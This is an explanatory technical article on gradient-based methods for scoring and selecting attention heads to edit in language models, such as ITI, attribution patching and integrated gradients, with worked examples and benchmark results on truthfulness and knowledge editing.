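# Choosing which attention heads to edit in a language model by gradient saliency

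## What does it mean to choose attention heads for an edit?

Large language models often state falsehoods, sometimes even when their internal activity contains information that distinguishes the true answer from the false one. One family of methods tries to correct these errors by changing a small number of the model's attention heads. An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) that gathers information from earlier words and adds it to the model's running state. LLaMA-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and a typical edit changes a few dozen.

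Every method that edits selected attention heads needs a way to choose them. Gradient saliency scores each head by the derivative of the model's loss, or of the model's score for an answer, with respect to that head. Some other methods train a classifier on each head, and others learn the choice during fine-tuning. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

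### The residual stream and the head output

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector at a token position and adds the result back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. A final matrix turns the last position's vector into a score for every possible next token.

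A layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, and a feed-forward network (MLP) that works on one position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. For each position $j$, a head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream. It also computes attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one and fix how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The head output is the weighted sum

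$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j .$$

Suppose an attention head at the last token of "The Space Needle is in downtown" puts a weight of 0.7 on "Needle" and spreads the remaining 0.3 over the other tokens. Its output is then mostly the value vector of "Needle".

That output is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps it into the much wider residual stream. Code usually stacks the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies once by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of separate contributions, one per head. This makes head-level editing possible, because one can change a single $z$ without changing the other heads in that layer. The change does affect the input to heads in later layers, which causes much of the difficulty in judging a head's importance.

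### What one can do to a head

The crudest intervention is ablation, which means removing a head. This can be done by setting $z$ to zero, though the head may never produce that value in normal use. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the alternatives: replacing $z$ with the head's mean, a random value, or the head's value on another input.

Activation patching takes the substitute activation from an input the researcher deliberately chooses. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs of the model. The first run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in", yields "Paris". The second, on "The Colosseum is in", yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.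 The test can't detect what the prompts share, such as the need for a place name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the technique's other names. In the version of causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) add noise to the subject's token vectors until the model loses the fact, then restore one internal state from the clean run and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

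Removal and patching are mainly diagnostic. Adding a steering vector is meant to change behaviour. It shifts $z$ in a chosen direction, possibly to a value no real input would produce. Rescaling is gentler in one respect, since it works with what the head already computes. Multiplying all of a head's value vectors by 1.5 multiplies $z$ by 1.5, while raising the attention weight on one token moves $z$ towards that token's value vector. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) uses rescaling only to choose heads. It learns a separate factor for each coordinate of $z$, keeps the heads whose factors changed the most, discards the factors, and trains vectors to add at those heads.

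Finally, one can change the weights, as knowledge editing does to make a model state a different fact. Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters one MLP matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, without changing the attention heads. Some activation edits are equivalent to weight edits. Adding a constant vector to a head's output has the same effect as adding a bias term to that layer, so one can save the edit as an ordinary modified model. An edit that varies from query to query can't be reduced to a constant bias term.

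### Which heads, which direction, what strength

Activation editing changes internal vectors while the model runs and leaves its weights as they are. At the level of heads it comes down to three decisions. One picks a set of heads, a vector $d$ for each of them, and a strength $\alpha$, and then replaces each selected head output by

$$z' = z + \alpha \cdot d .$$

The usual $d$ is a difference of means. One runs the model on questions followed by truthful answers and on the same questions followed by untruthful ones, and records $z$ each time. In the notation of Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, the vector for a head is

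$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left(z^{+} - z^{-}\right),$$

where $D$ is the set of question–answer triples, $z^{+}$ comes from the truthful answer and $z^{-}$ from the untruthful one. It points from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one.

The decisions interact, so it is hard to attribute a result to the choice of heads alone. Editing twice as many heads also makes the overall edit stronger, so a comparison between two ways of choosing heads is not very informative unless $\alpha$ is tuned well for each. The units of $\alpha$ also differ between methods. Some multiply the raw difference of means by $\alpha$, while others measure $\alpha$ in standard deviations, so an $\alpha$ of 15 can be a different strength in different papers.

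Most methods choose a fixed head set by averaging each head's score over a dataset and using the same top-scoring heads for every input. Query-specific selection instead chooses heads separately for each input.

### How to tell whether an edit worked

The standard test for truthfulness edits is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories written to draw out popular misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model of the time answered that you get seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "No comment". *TruthfulQA* therefore also scores whether answers are informative, and multiplies the two scores to get a combined one, True\*Info. A person with internet access gave answers that were both truthful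 and informative 87% of the time. In practice, fine-tuned language models do most of the grading. Lin and colleagues' truth grader agreed with human judgements on 90–96% of answers from models outside its training data.

The multiple-choice scores use the probabilities the model assigns to reference answers, not text it generates. For MC1, the evaluator compares one correct answer with four or five wrong ones and counts the question as right if the correct answer has the highest probability. Random guessing gets about one in five questions right. MC2 uses all the reference answers, true and false, and measures the share of their total probability that falls on the true ones. An edit can therefore raise MC2 without changing how the answers rank.

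These scores have a known flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question, using only regularities in the answers. The benchmark's makers responded with a two-option version, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports very similar performance on both versions, so past results are probably sound. The concern was mostly that models shown all the options at once could pick the odd one out, which MC1 as described above does not allow. An edit that learns from TruthfulQA's own answers might still pick up some of their phrasing patterns, so a high MC1 score from such an edit deserves a little suspicion.

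Knowledge editing needs different measures, and Meng and colleagues define three on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to insert. Success is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. Generalisation applies the same test to rewordings of the prompt. Specificity measures whether the model keeps the old answer for neighbouring subjects where it is still right. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. All three are needed, because ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 100% on success and 96.6% on generalisation, but only 10.3% on specificity, against 83.0% for the unedited model. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same measures. "Success" can also mean that the new answer is the most probable of all, a stricter test that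 Meng and colleagues use on another dataset in the same paper.

### Inference-Time Intervention

The reference procedure for editing heads comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). They joined each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs with a true or false label, ran the model over them, and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head they then trained a linear probe, a classifier of the form

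$$p(z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle\theta, z\rangle),$$

on four fifths of the pairs, and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Many heads in LLaMA-7B came out no better than chance. The best, the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

Li and colleagues ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top $K$. During generation they added $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each selected head at every new token, where $\theta$ is here the direction they had chosen for the head, scaled to unit length, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. They chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$, a shift of 15 standard deviations, after a sweep on 81 questions. Even shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

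ITI became known for its result on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, where it raised True\*Info from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another such model, True\*Info rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna became more truthful partly by saying less. Its informativeness, calculated by dividing True\*Info by the truthfulness score, fell from roughly 93% to 84%, whereas Alpaca's barely fell. Multiple-choice accuracy rose far less, from 27.8% to 31.9% on Alpaca. On plain LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions to learn from, ITI reached a True\*Info of 43.5%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt reached 49.5%. These figures are for small models from 2023 and matter now mainly because later methods use ITI as their baseline.

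The variants that Li and colleagues ran on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength, are more informative about the choice of heads. The last column measures how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Heads edited | Direction | True\*Info (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Shift (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 30.5 | 25.7 | 0 |
| top heads | random | 31.2 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
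| top heads | probe weights | 34.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| top heads | difference of means | 42.3 | 28.8 | 0.27 |
| all heads | difference of means | 35.4 | 28.3 | 0.08 |
| single coordinates from any head | difference of means | 39.2 | 28.7 | 1.95 |

Editing the top heads beat editing all of them by about seven points, which supports editing only a few heads. But the comparison doesn't include 48 heads drawn at random, so it doesn't establish that probe accuracy finds the right ones.

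A head's probe accuracy may not show whether the head affects the model's answers. A probe measures how well a head's output separates true from false answers, without using the model's own answer. Deleting every layer after the head would leave its probe accuracy unchanged, so a head may score well even if later layers don't use what it carries. Meng and colleagues name this as a general weakness of probing. The observation that motivated ITI also supports this concern. On LLaMA-7B, probe accuracy exceeded the accuracy of the model's written answers by 40 percentage points, so much of what the probes pick up doesn't reach the output. A probe can also give a low score to a head that does affect the answers. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that features tied to a behaviour are often entangled in a head's output, where a linear classifier can miss them.

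ITI does contain a gradient. The derivative of $\log p(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $(1-p)\,\theta$, so shifting a head's output along the probe's weights is a gradient step. The step raises the probe's estimated probability of truthfulness, but this need not make the model's answer truthful. The probe's direction worked clearly less well than the difference of means, and Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. They tested directions within heads, but the same gap between correlation and cause affects the ranking of heads. A gradient score instead differentiates the model's own answer score with respect to the head's output, backpropagating through every later layer.

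## How does a gradient become a score for a head?

The gradient with respect to a head's output $z$ is a vector with one number for each coordinate of $z$, but ranking heads requires a single number per head. Several methods reduce the vector to one number, and they can rank the same heads differently because they estimate different quantities.

The target $m$ is a single number computed from the model's output, such as the loss or the logit of an answer (the raw score the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities). The gradient $\partial m/\partial z$ is the rate at which the target changes with each coordinate of the head output $z$.

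### Putting a gate on each head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a gate $\xi$. At $\xi = 1$ the model runs as usual, and at $\xi = 0$ the head is gone. To score a head one leaves the gate at 1 and asks how fast the target would change if it moved. The gated output is $\xi z$, so the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial \xi}\right|_{\xi=1} = z\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z} = \sum_k z_k\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_k}.$$

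Michel and colleagues put the gate after the output matrix $W_O$, but this doesn't change the score. If $u$ is the gradient at the output of $W_O$, backpropagation gives $W_O^{\top}u$ as the gradient at its input, and $(W_O z)\cdot u = z\cdot(W_O^{\top}u)$.

If the target were linear in the gate, closing the gate would change the target by exactly $-z\cdot\partial m/\partial z$. The gate score is therefore a first-order estimate of how ablating the head to zero would change the target. A head gets a low score if its output is small, if later layers are barely sensitive to that output, or if they are sensitive only to directions in which it has no component. The score doesn't depend on how the head computed its output. As *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out, a head that attends sharply to one token and a head that spreads its attention widely can score about the same when their outputs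 are comparable.

Michel and colleagues use the loss $L$ as the target, take the absolute value on each example $x$, and average over a dataset:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,z\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\right|.$$

One forward and one backward pass per example are enough to score every head at once. The scores can be used for pruning, which means removing heads permanently to make a model smaller. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first eliminated about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT (an early language model with 144 heads) without a noticeable loss of quality. Ranking heads by $I_h$ even worked better than ranking them by the quality lost when each head alone was removed. This is a little surprising, because the gradient only estimates what the single-head test measures. Noise is a likely reason, since removing one head from the translation model's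 encoder made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads. Most of the measured differences were therefore too small to rank.

Pruning results mainly show that low-scoring heads are safe to remove. An edit changes the top few dozen heads rather than removing them, so the pruning results only indirectly support choosing heads to edit this way.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces $z$ with $z'$, the head's output on another input, instead of with zero. To first order, the effect on the target is

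$$m(z') - m(z) \approx (z'-z)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}.$$

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method of the same name as a fast substitute for activation patching. Setting the replacement value $z'$ to zero gives $-z\cdot\partial m/\partial z$, which is the gate score with its sign reversed.

The procedure needs a forward pass on each of the two inputs, to record $z$ and $z'$, and one backward pass to get the gradient. After these three passes, scoring every head at every token position takes only multiplication. Activation patching needs another forward pass for each head, or 1,024 for LLaMA-7B, and many more to patch each token position separately. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda estimates that the procedure is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching.

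Published versions differ in which run they start from. Nanda starts with the corrupted run, where the model gives the wrong answer, and estimates the effect of putting clean activations into it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) starts with the clean run and puts corrupted activations in. The choice can change how heads rank. For example, if either of two heads can supply the right answer alone, restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run does little, so both heads look important only when the method starts from the corrupted run. That starting point seems the closer match for an edit meant to repair wrong answers.

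The formula treats the model as linear between $z$ and $z'$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of its error to the curvature this ignores. Both Nanda and Kramár et al. recommend using the formula as a filter, ranking all components by the estimate and then running activation patching on the top-ranked ones.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient gives the slope at only one point, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the function from 0 to 1.

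Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the current value. Written for a head output with baseline $z_0$, it is

$$(z-z_0)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\bigl(z_0+t(z-z_0)\bigr)\,dt.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the attributions of all inputs add up to the difference in the function's value between baseline and input. So if only one head moves along the path, its integrated score equals the exact effect of moving it.

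That exactness takes a lot of computation because each head needs its own path. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead blend the token vectors of the two prompts, so that one path serves every component, and they find five steps sufficient. Because all the heads change together along this path, a head's score may not equal the effect of patching that head alone. Another variant uses a path that scales the attention weights from zero to their actual values. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports that pruning heads by this score works about as well as pruning by a gate-type gradient score.

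### Direct logit attribution

Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can also read off what a head adds to an answer's logit without differentiating anything. Let $r_y$ be the row of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of token $y$. Ignoring the normalisation step before that matrix, the head's direct contribution at the last position $i$ is

$$r_y\cdot W_O z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\; r_y\cdot W_O v_j .$$

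The right-hand side splits the contribution further, by the token the head took its information from. Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect the head has by changing the input to later layers. An early head may have nearly all its effect this way, by moving information that later heads use, and its score is then near zero. The gradient of the same logit includes both direct and indirect effects, so the gate score equals the direct contribution plus a first-order estimate of the indirect effects (again ignoring normalisation).

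Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use the split by source token to choose which heads to edit. They study prompts in which a user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, which should take priority. They decompose the logit of the token the model ranks first and select the heads where the user's instruction contributes more to it than the system prompt does, by some margin. In those heads, they scale up the value vectors of the system prompt and scale down those of the user's instruction. On one set of simple conflicts, this raised the rate of following the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.2% to 83.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The latter is a rare result for a model well above 13 billion parameters, though the gains come from the choice of heads and the rescaling together.

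### One head, four scores

A made-up example shows how far these scores can differ. A head outputs a single number $z$, and the target is $m = 0.5z + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$. The term $0.5z$ is the head's direct contribution, and the ReLU term comes from a later layer that responds only when $z$ exceeds 1. The head outputs $z = 2$ on the current input and $z' = 1.5$ on another. The gradient at $z = 2$ is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$.

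| Score | Quantity it estimates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | drop in the target if the head vanished, from the slope at its current output | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | the same drop, from the average slope along the way | 2 |
| Direct logit attribution | what the head adds to the target without going through later layers | 1 |
| Attribution patching | change in the target if the head produced its output from the other input | −0.75 |

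Removing this head lowers the target from 2 to 0, so integrated gradients is exact and the gate score is too high by half. The attribution-patching value is also exact, because the target is linear between 1.5 and 2. Direct logit attribution is also correct, but it measures a narrower quantity.

### Choices that change the ranking

The choice of target can change which heads score highest, even with the same formula and model. Suppose a head raises the logits of all city names equally. If the target is the logit of "Paris", the head scores highly on a question whose answer is Paris, even though it doesn't help the model choose Paris over Rome. Using the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the false one as the target removes this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this difference to probabilities, which exaggerate changes near a threshold, and to the log-probability of the right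 answer, which can saturate.

The loss is closely related to the logit difference. With only two possible answers and a logit difference $\Delta$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial z},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true answer. On a single query the two targets therefore rank heads identically by absolute score. Once one averages over queries they may not, because the loss gives each query a weight of $1-p$. A query that the model answers correctly with 99% probability counts for one fiftieth as much as a query on which it is undecided. For correcting errors this weighting could be an advantage, as it concentrates on the queries where the model does badly.

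A plain gradient doesn't work for some targets. Researchers often measure the effect of a patch by the KL divergence between the model's output before and after it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) note in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every component. Integrated gradients avoids this by taking gradients away from that point. The loss and the logit difference both require the true answer, so they work on a labelled dataset but not when a user asks a new question. Zeng and colleagues use the token the model ranks first, which needs no label. If that token is wrong, though, the heads with high scores are ones that support the error.

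A single gate covers the head at every token position, so its score is the sum of $z_i\cdot\partial m/\partial z_i$ over the whole prompt. Many edits change the head only at the last token or at the tokens the model generates. A head whose effect comes mostly from the middle of the question can then have a high total score but be nearly useless to edit. Summing only over the positions that the edit will change would make more sense. Nanda notes that attribution-patching scores add up exactly over positions, so they can be kept separate without extra work until the edit is settled.

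When the target is the logit difference, a positive gate score means that a slight increase in the head's scale favours the true answer, and a negative score means that it favours the false one. With the loss as the target, the signs reverse. Pruning and circuit studies usually drop the sign because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, selecting only the highest signed scores would discard components with a strong negative effect. In Michel and colleagues' encoder, removing any one of eight heads made a significant difference, and for four of them the translations improved. Someone who plans to scale heads up needs the sign, however, because a ranking by absolute value mixes heads that help with heads that hurt.

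How one averages can matter as much. Suppose a head scores $+0.5$ on one query and $-0.5$ on another. The average is

$$\frac{0.5 + (-0.5)}{2} = 0, \qquad\text{while}\qquad \frac{|0.5| + |-0.5|}{2} = 0.5$$

is the average of the absolute values. A second head that scores $+0.3$ on both queries gets 0.3 either way. It comes first if one averages the signed scores, and last if one takes absolute values first. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take absolute values first, so that examples with opposite signs don't cancel. Kramár and colleagues do the same in their estimate, even though they define a component's true contribution with the absolute value outside the average.

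Taking absolute values makes sense for pruning, since a head that matters in opposite ways on different inputs still matters. It is much less clearly right for a fixed edit, because if one scales a head up by the same factor on every query, the gains and losses cancel, and the head with the steady 0.3 is the better choice. Absolute values seem better suited to finding candidates for query-specific selection, where one can scale the same head up on one query and down on the next.

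Michel and colleagues also divide each score by the Euclidean norm of all the scores in its layer. If one layer has two heads that score 3 and 4, and another has two that score 0.3 and 0.4, the norms are 5 and 0.5, and both layers end up with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. This keeps a few layers with large gradients from filling the whole list, but it also hides that the heads in the first layer have ten times the estimated effect of those in the second.

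### Scoring the edit itself

The gate score estimates what happens when one scales a head's existing output. Most truthfulness edits do something else: they add a steering vector $d$ with strength $\alpha$. The first-order effect of that edit is

$$m(z+\alpha d) - m(z) \approx \alpha\, d\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}.$$

Both formulas use the same gradient, but here it multiplies $d$ instead of $z$, so the two scores may rank heads differently. For example, suppose two heads have two-coordinate outputs and the same steering vector $d=(0,1)$, with $\alpha=1$.

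| | Head output $z$ | Gradient | Gate score | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 0) | (0.1, 0.5) | 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Head B | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gate score ranks B first, yet the edit has five times as much effect through A. Head A currently outputs nothing along its second coordinate, the one later layers respond to most, so removing A would change little, but pushing it along that coordinate changes a lot. A good pruning score therefore isn't automatically a good steering score. This result is derived from the formulas, not taken from a published finding, and it doesn't establish how often this happens with real heads.

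If one already has a steering vector $d$ for each head, computing $d\cdot\partial m/\partial z$ takes no more compute than the gate score. For ITI, which shifts each head by $\alpha\sigma\theta$, the matching score would be $\sigma\,\theta\cdot\partial m/\partial z$. Without a steering vector, one could rank heads by the length of the gradient, which is the largest first-order effect a push of length 1 can have. In the example, A also scores higher on this measure, at about 0.51 to 0.41.

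Attribution patching is closer to steering than the gate score is, because it multiplies the gradient by a difference of activations, $z'-z$, and the usual steering vector is an average of such differences. If the gradient were the same on every query, the average attribution-patching score over the same pairs would equal the first-order effect of adding their mean difference. In practice the gradient varies, so a head can score well with each query's own difference but poorly with the average one.

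All of this holds for small changes to one head, but ITI shifts 48 heads at once, each by 15 standard deviations. Nanda notes that attribution scores add up across heads in the same layer but not across layers, because editing an earlier head changes the input to later ones. Pruning has the same problem, and *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) deals with it by recomputing the scores after each removal. Steering could do the same by editing one head and recomputing the gradients before choosing the next, which would take another forward and backward pass each time.

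### Reversed Attention

The scores so far treat the head output as given. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) goes back one step further to the attention weights that produced that output, and uses the backward pass to map how each head's attention would have to change to lower the loss.

The map follows from the definition $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. Write $e_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$ for the gradient of the loss at position $i$. Giving more weight to token $j$ adds more of $v_j$ to the output, which changes the loss at the rate $e_i\cdot v_j$. The weights in a row must sum to one, however, so extra weight on one token comes out of the others. Taking this into account, and writing $n$ for the length of the head output, one gets

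$$R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{n}}\,\bigl(e_i\cdot v_j - e_i\cdot z_i\bigr).$$

The bracket compares token $j$ with the head's current mix of tokens. If $R_{ij}$ is negative, attending more to $j$ would lower the loss, and a step of gradient descent (the ordinary training procedure) would push attention toward $j$.

Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of". The model continued with "Florence", and they ran the backward pass with that word as the target. In the head with the largest map, the gradient pointed toward more attention to "Italy" and less to "France". The map depends on the target, as the other scores do. On the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", the map for one head in the smallest GPT-2 had a strong entry for "tomato" when the target was "tomato", and for "Cherry" when the target was "cherry". The head's ordinary attention map put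 most of its weight on the line break at the start, which gives little information about either answer.

To rank heads, Katz and Wolf take the norm of each head's map and average it over examples. They tested the ranking by switching off all the heads, switching them back on from the top of the list, and measuring the area under the resulting accuracy curve. In their main comparison for GPT-2 XL, with five solved examples in the prompt, this ranking beat one based on activation patching on all six tasks. For naming capitals, the areas were 0.42 for the gradient ranking, 0.40 for activation patching and 0.19 for a random order. For naming an athlete's sport, they were 0.44, 0.34 and 0.21. With only one solved example, activation patching did better on four of the six tasks. The gradient ranking takes far less compute. However, the comparison doesn't include the gate score or attribution patching,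 and Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient methods might do as well or better, so it isn't clear that using attention maps improves the ranking.

The map can miss important heads because it subtracts $e_i\cdot z_i$, the gate score at position $i$. If a head puts all its attention on one token, then $v_j = z_i for that token and every entry in the row is zero, however much the answer depends on the head. A large map therefore indicates that redirecting the head's attention would help, which is useful for editing attention weights. The gradient with respect to $z$ is a more direct guide for adding a vector to the head output.

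Katz and Wolf averaged their maps over training examples and added a scaled version to each head's attention weights, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-2 XL's accuracy at naming antonyms rose from 18% to 56%. The method requires prompts of identical length and format. It also changes every head, so the result supports using the maps to edit attention but doesn't test whether choosing heads by the maps' norms finds the right ones.

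## Do high-scoring heads really cause the behaviour?

A gradient score estimates how much the model's score for the answer would change if a head were removed or patched, meaning that its output was replaced with its output from another input. In a small model, one can check these estimates by removing or patching every head in turn and comparing the measured ranking with the predicted one. This takes too long in a large model, so the usual shortcut is to patch only the top-ranked heads. That reveals scores that are too high, but misses important heads whose scores are wrongly near zero.

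### Necessity and sufficiency

A head is necessary for a behaviour if removing it harms the behaviour, which can be tested by putting the head's corrupted activation into the clean run. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back, which can be tested by putting its clean activation into the corrupted run. The two tests can disagree completely. For example, if either of two heads can supply the information the model needs, corrupting one leaves the behaviour intact, while restoring one brings it back, so each head is sufficient but neither is necessary.

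| How the heads combine | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | score stays at 1 | score rises from 0 to 1 |
| The model needs both heads | score falls from 1 to 0 | score stays at 0 |

If either head A or head B is enough to produce the behaviour, neither is necessary, so a study that tests only for necessity can miss both. A study that tests only for sufficiency can miss both when the behaviour requires the two heads together.

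An edit pushes a head to do more than it normally does, so showing that a head is necessary doesn't show that editing it will help. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) distinguish necessary from beneficial attention to a particular word. A head's attention to the word is necessary if accuracy falls when they cut it to 1%, and beneficial if accuracy rises when they force it up to 99%. A necessary head can already be doing its job as well as it can, so pushing it further gains nothing.

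### Saturation, cancellation and backup heads

A gradient measures the effect of small changes, so it can miss the effect of a large one. This happens easily in attention, where a softmax turns a head's match scores for the tokens into attention weights. Suppose there are two tokens, and the first one's match score is higher by 10. The softmax gives it a weight of 0.99995, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score gap is only 0.000045. Suppose also that patching an earlier head would lower the gap by 20, from 10 to −10. The linear estimate is that the weight falls by 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009. The weight actually falls to 0.00005, so the later head attends almost entirely to the other token. Because the softmax is saturated, the earlier head's saliency through this route is close to zero, even though it controls which token the later head attends to.

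Cancellation between direct and indirect effects can also hide a head. Take a head with output $z$ and the target

$$m = z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1.4),$$

where the first term is the head's direct contribution and the second comes from a later layer that pushes back once $z$ exceeds 1.4. At $z = 2$ the direct slope is +1 and the indirect slope is −1, so the gradient is zero. But patching $z$ from 2 to 1 lowers the target from 1.4 to 1. A score near zero isn't always a mistake, since the two effects might really cancel over the whole change. The problem is that when two large effects nearly cancel, a modest error in one of them can be as big as the result.

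Backup heads produce the opposite error. Suppose head A contributes $a = 2$ to the target, and head B tops the total up to 1.8 whenever A falls short:

$$m = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(1.8 - a).$$

Head A normally adds 2 to the target, and head B adds nothing. If we remove A, B adds 1.8, so the target falls by only 0.2. A's gate score is 2, ten times the measured effect of removing it. Removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both heads lowers the target by the full 2.

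The knockout may not give the better answer here. If an edit raises A's output from 2 to 3, B stays at zero, so the target rises by 1, as the gradient predicts. Someone who screened candidates by knocking out one head at a time would discard A, even though it responds well to editing.

This example is made up, but real models seem to contain such redundancy. Maka and colleagues found heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, an open model that can translate, that attend strongly to a relevant word. When they cut that attention to almost nothing, any change in accuracy was within the range of noise. They suspect that other heads attending to the same word make up for the loss, though they didn't test this by removing several heads together.

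Kramár and colleagues found in 2024 that saturated attention and cancellation both cause false negatives in attribution patching. Their corrected version, AtP\*, handles saturation by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. In the softmax example, this gives the correct fall of 0.9999 instead of 0.0009. To counter cancellation, AtP\* blocks the gradient through part of the later network, so that the direct and indirect slopes no longer add up to zero. In the earlier cancellation example, blocking the later layer leaves a slope of 1 and an estimated effect of −1. The true effect is −0.4, so the size is wrong, but the head now makes the shortlist.

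Kramár and colleagues compared fast substitutes for activation patching and found that plain attribution patching beat the alternatives and that AtP\* improved on it further. They also give a way to bound the probability that AtP\* has missed something important, which testing only the highest-scoring heads can't provide. Neither of the two changes AtP\* makes to attribution patching targets backup heads.

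### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang take a more general approach to the same errors. Write $\delta = z' - z$ for the change in the head's output. Then

$$m(z+\delta) - m(z) = \delta\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term accounts for how the slope itself changes as one moves along $\delta$, and the correction consists of adding it.

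The matrix $H$ is far too large to compute in full, but the correction only requires the vector $H\delta$. A backward pass gives the gradient, multiplying it by $\delta$ gives a single number, and differentiating that number in a second backward pass gives $H\delta$. Zhang and Wang put the total at about three times the computation of a single backward pass. On Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, scoring all components took 2.2 seconds per prompt instead of 0.8.

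The method covers every head with the same two passes by computing one joint product and taking each head's share. Algebraically, that share also includes the head's interactions with all the others, which the formula for patching one head leaves out. An exact correction requires a separate product for each head.

The correction doesn't fix severe saturation, because the second derivative of a saturated softmax is also close to zero. In the earlier example, it changes the estimate from −0.0009 to −0.01, when the true change is −1. Zhang and Wang also propose a version that splits $\delta$ into several steps and corrects at each one. With five steps, the estimate becomes −0.86.

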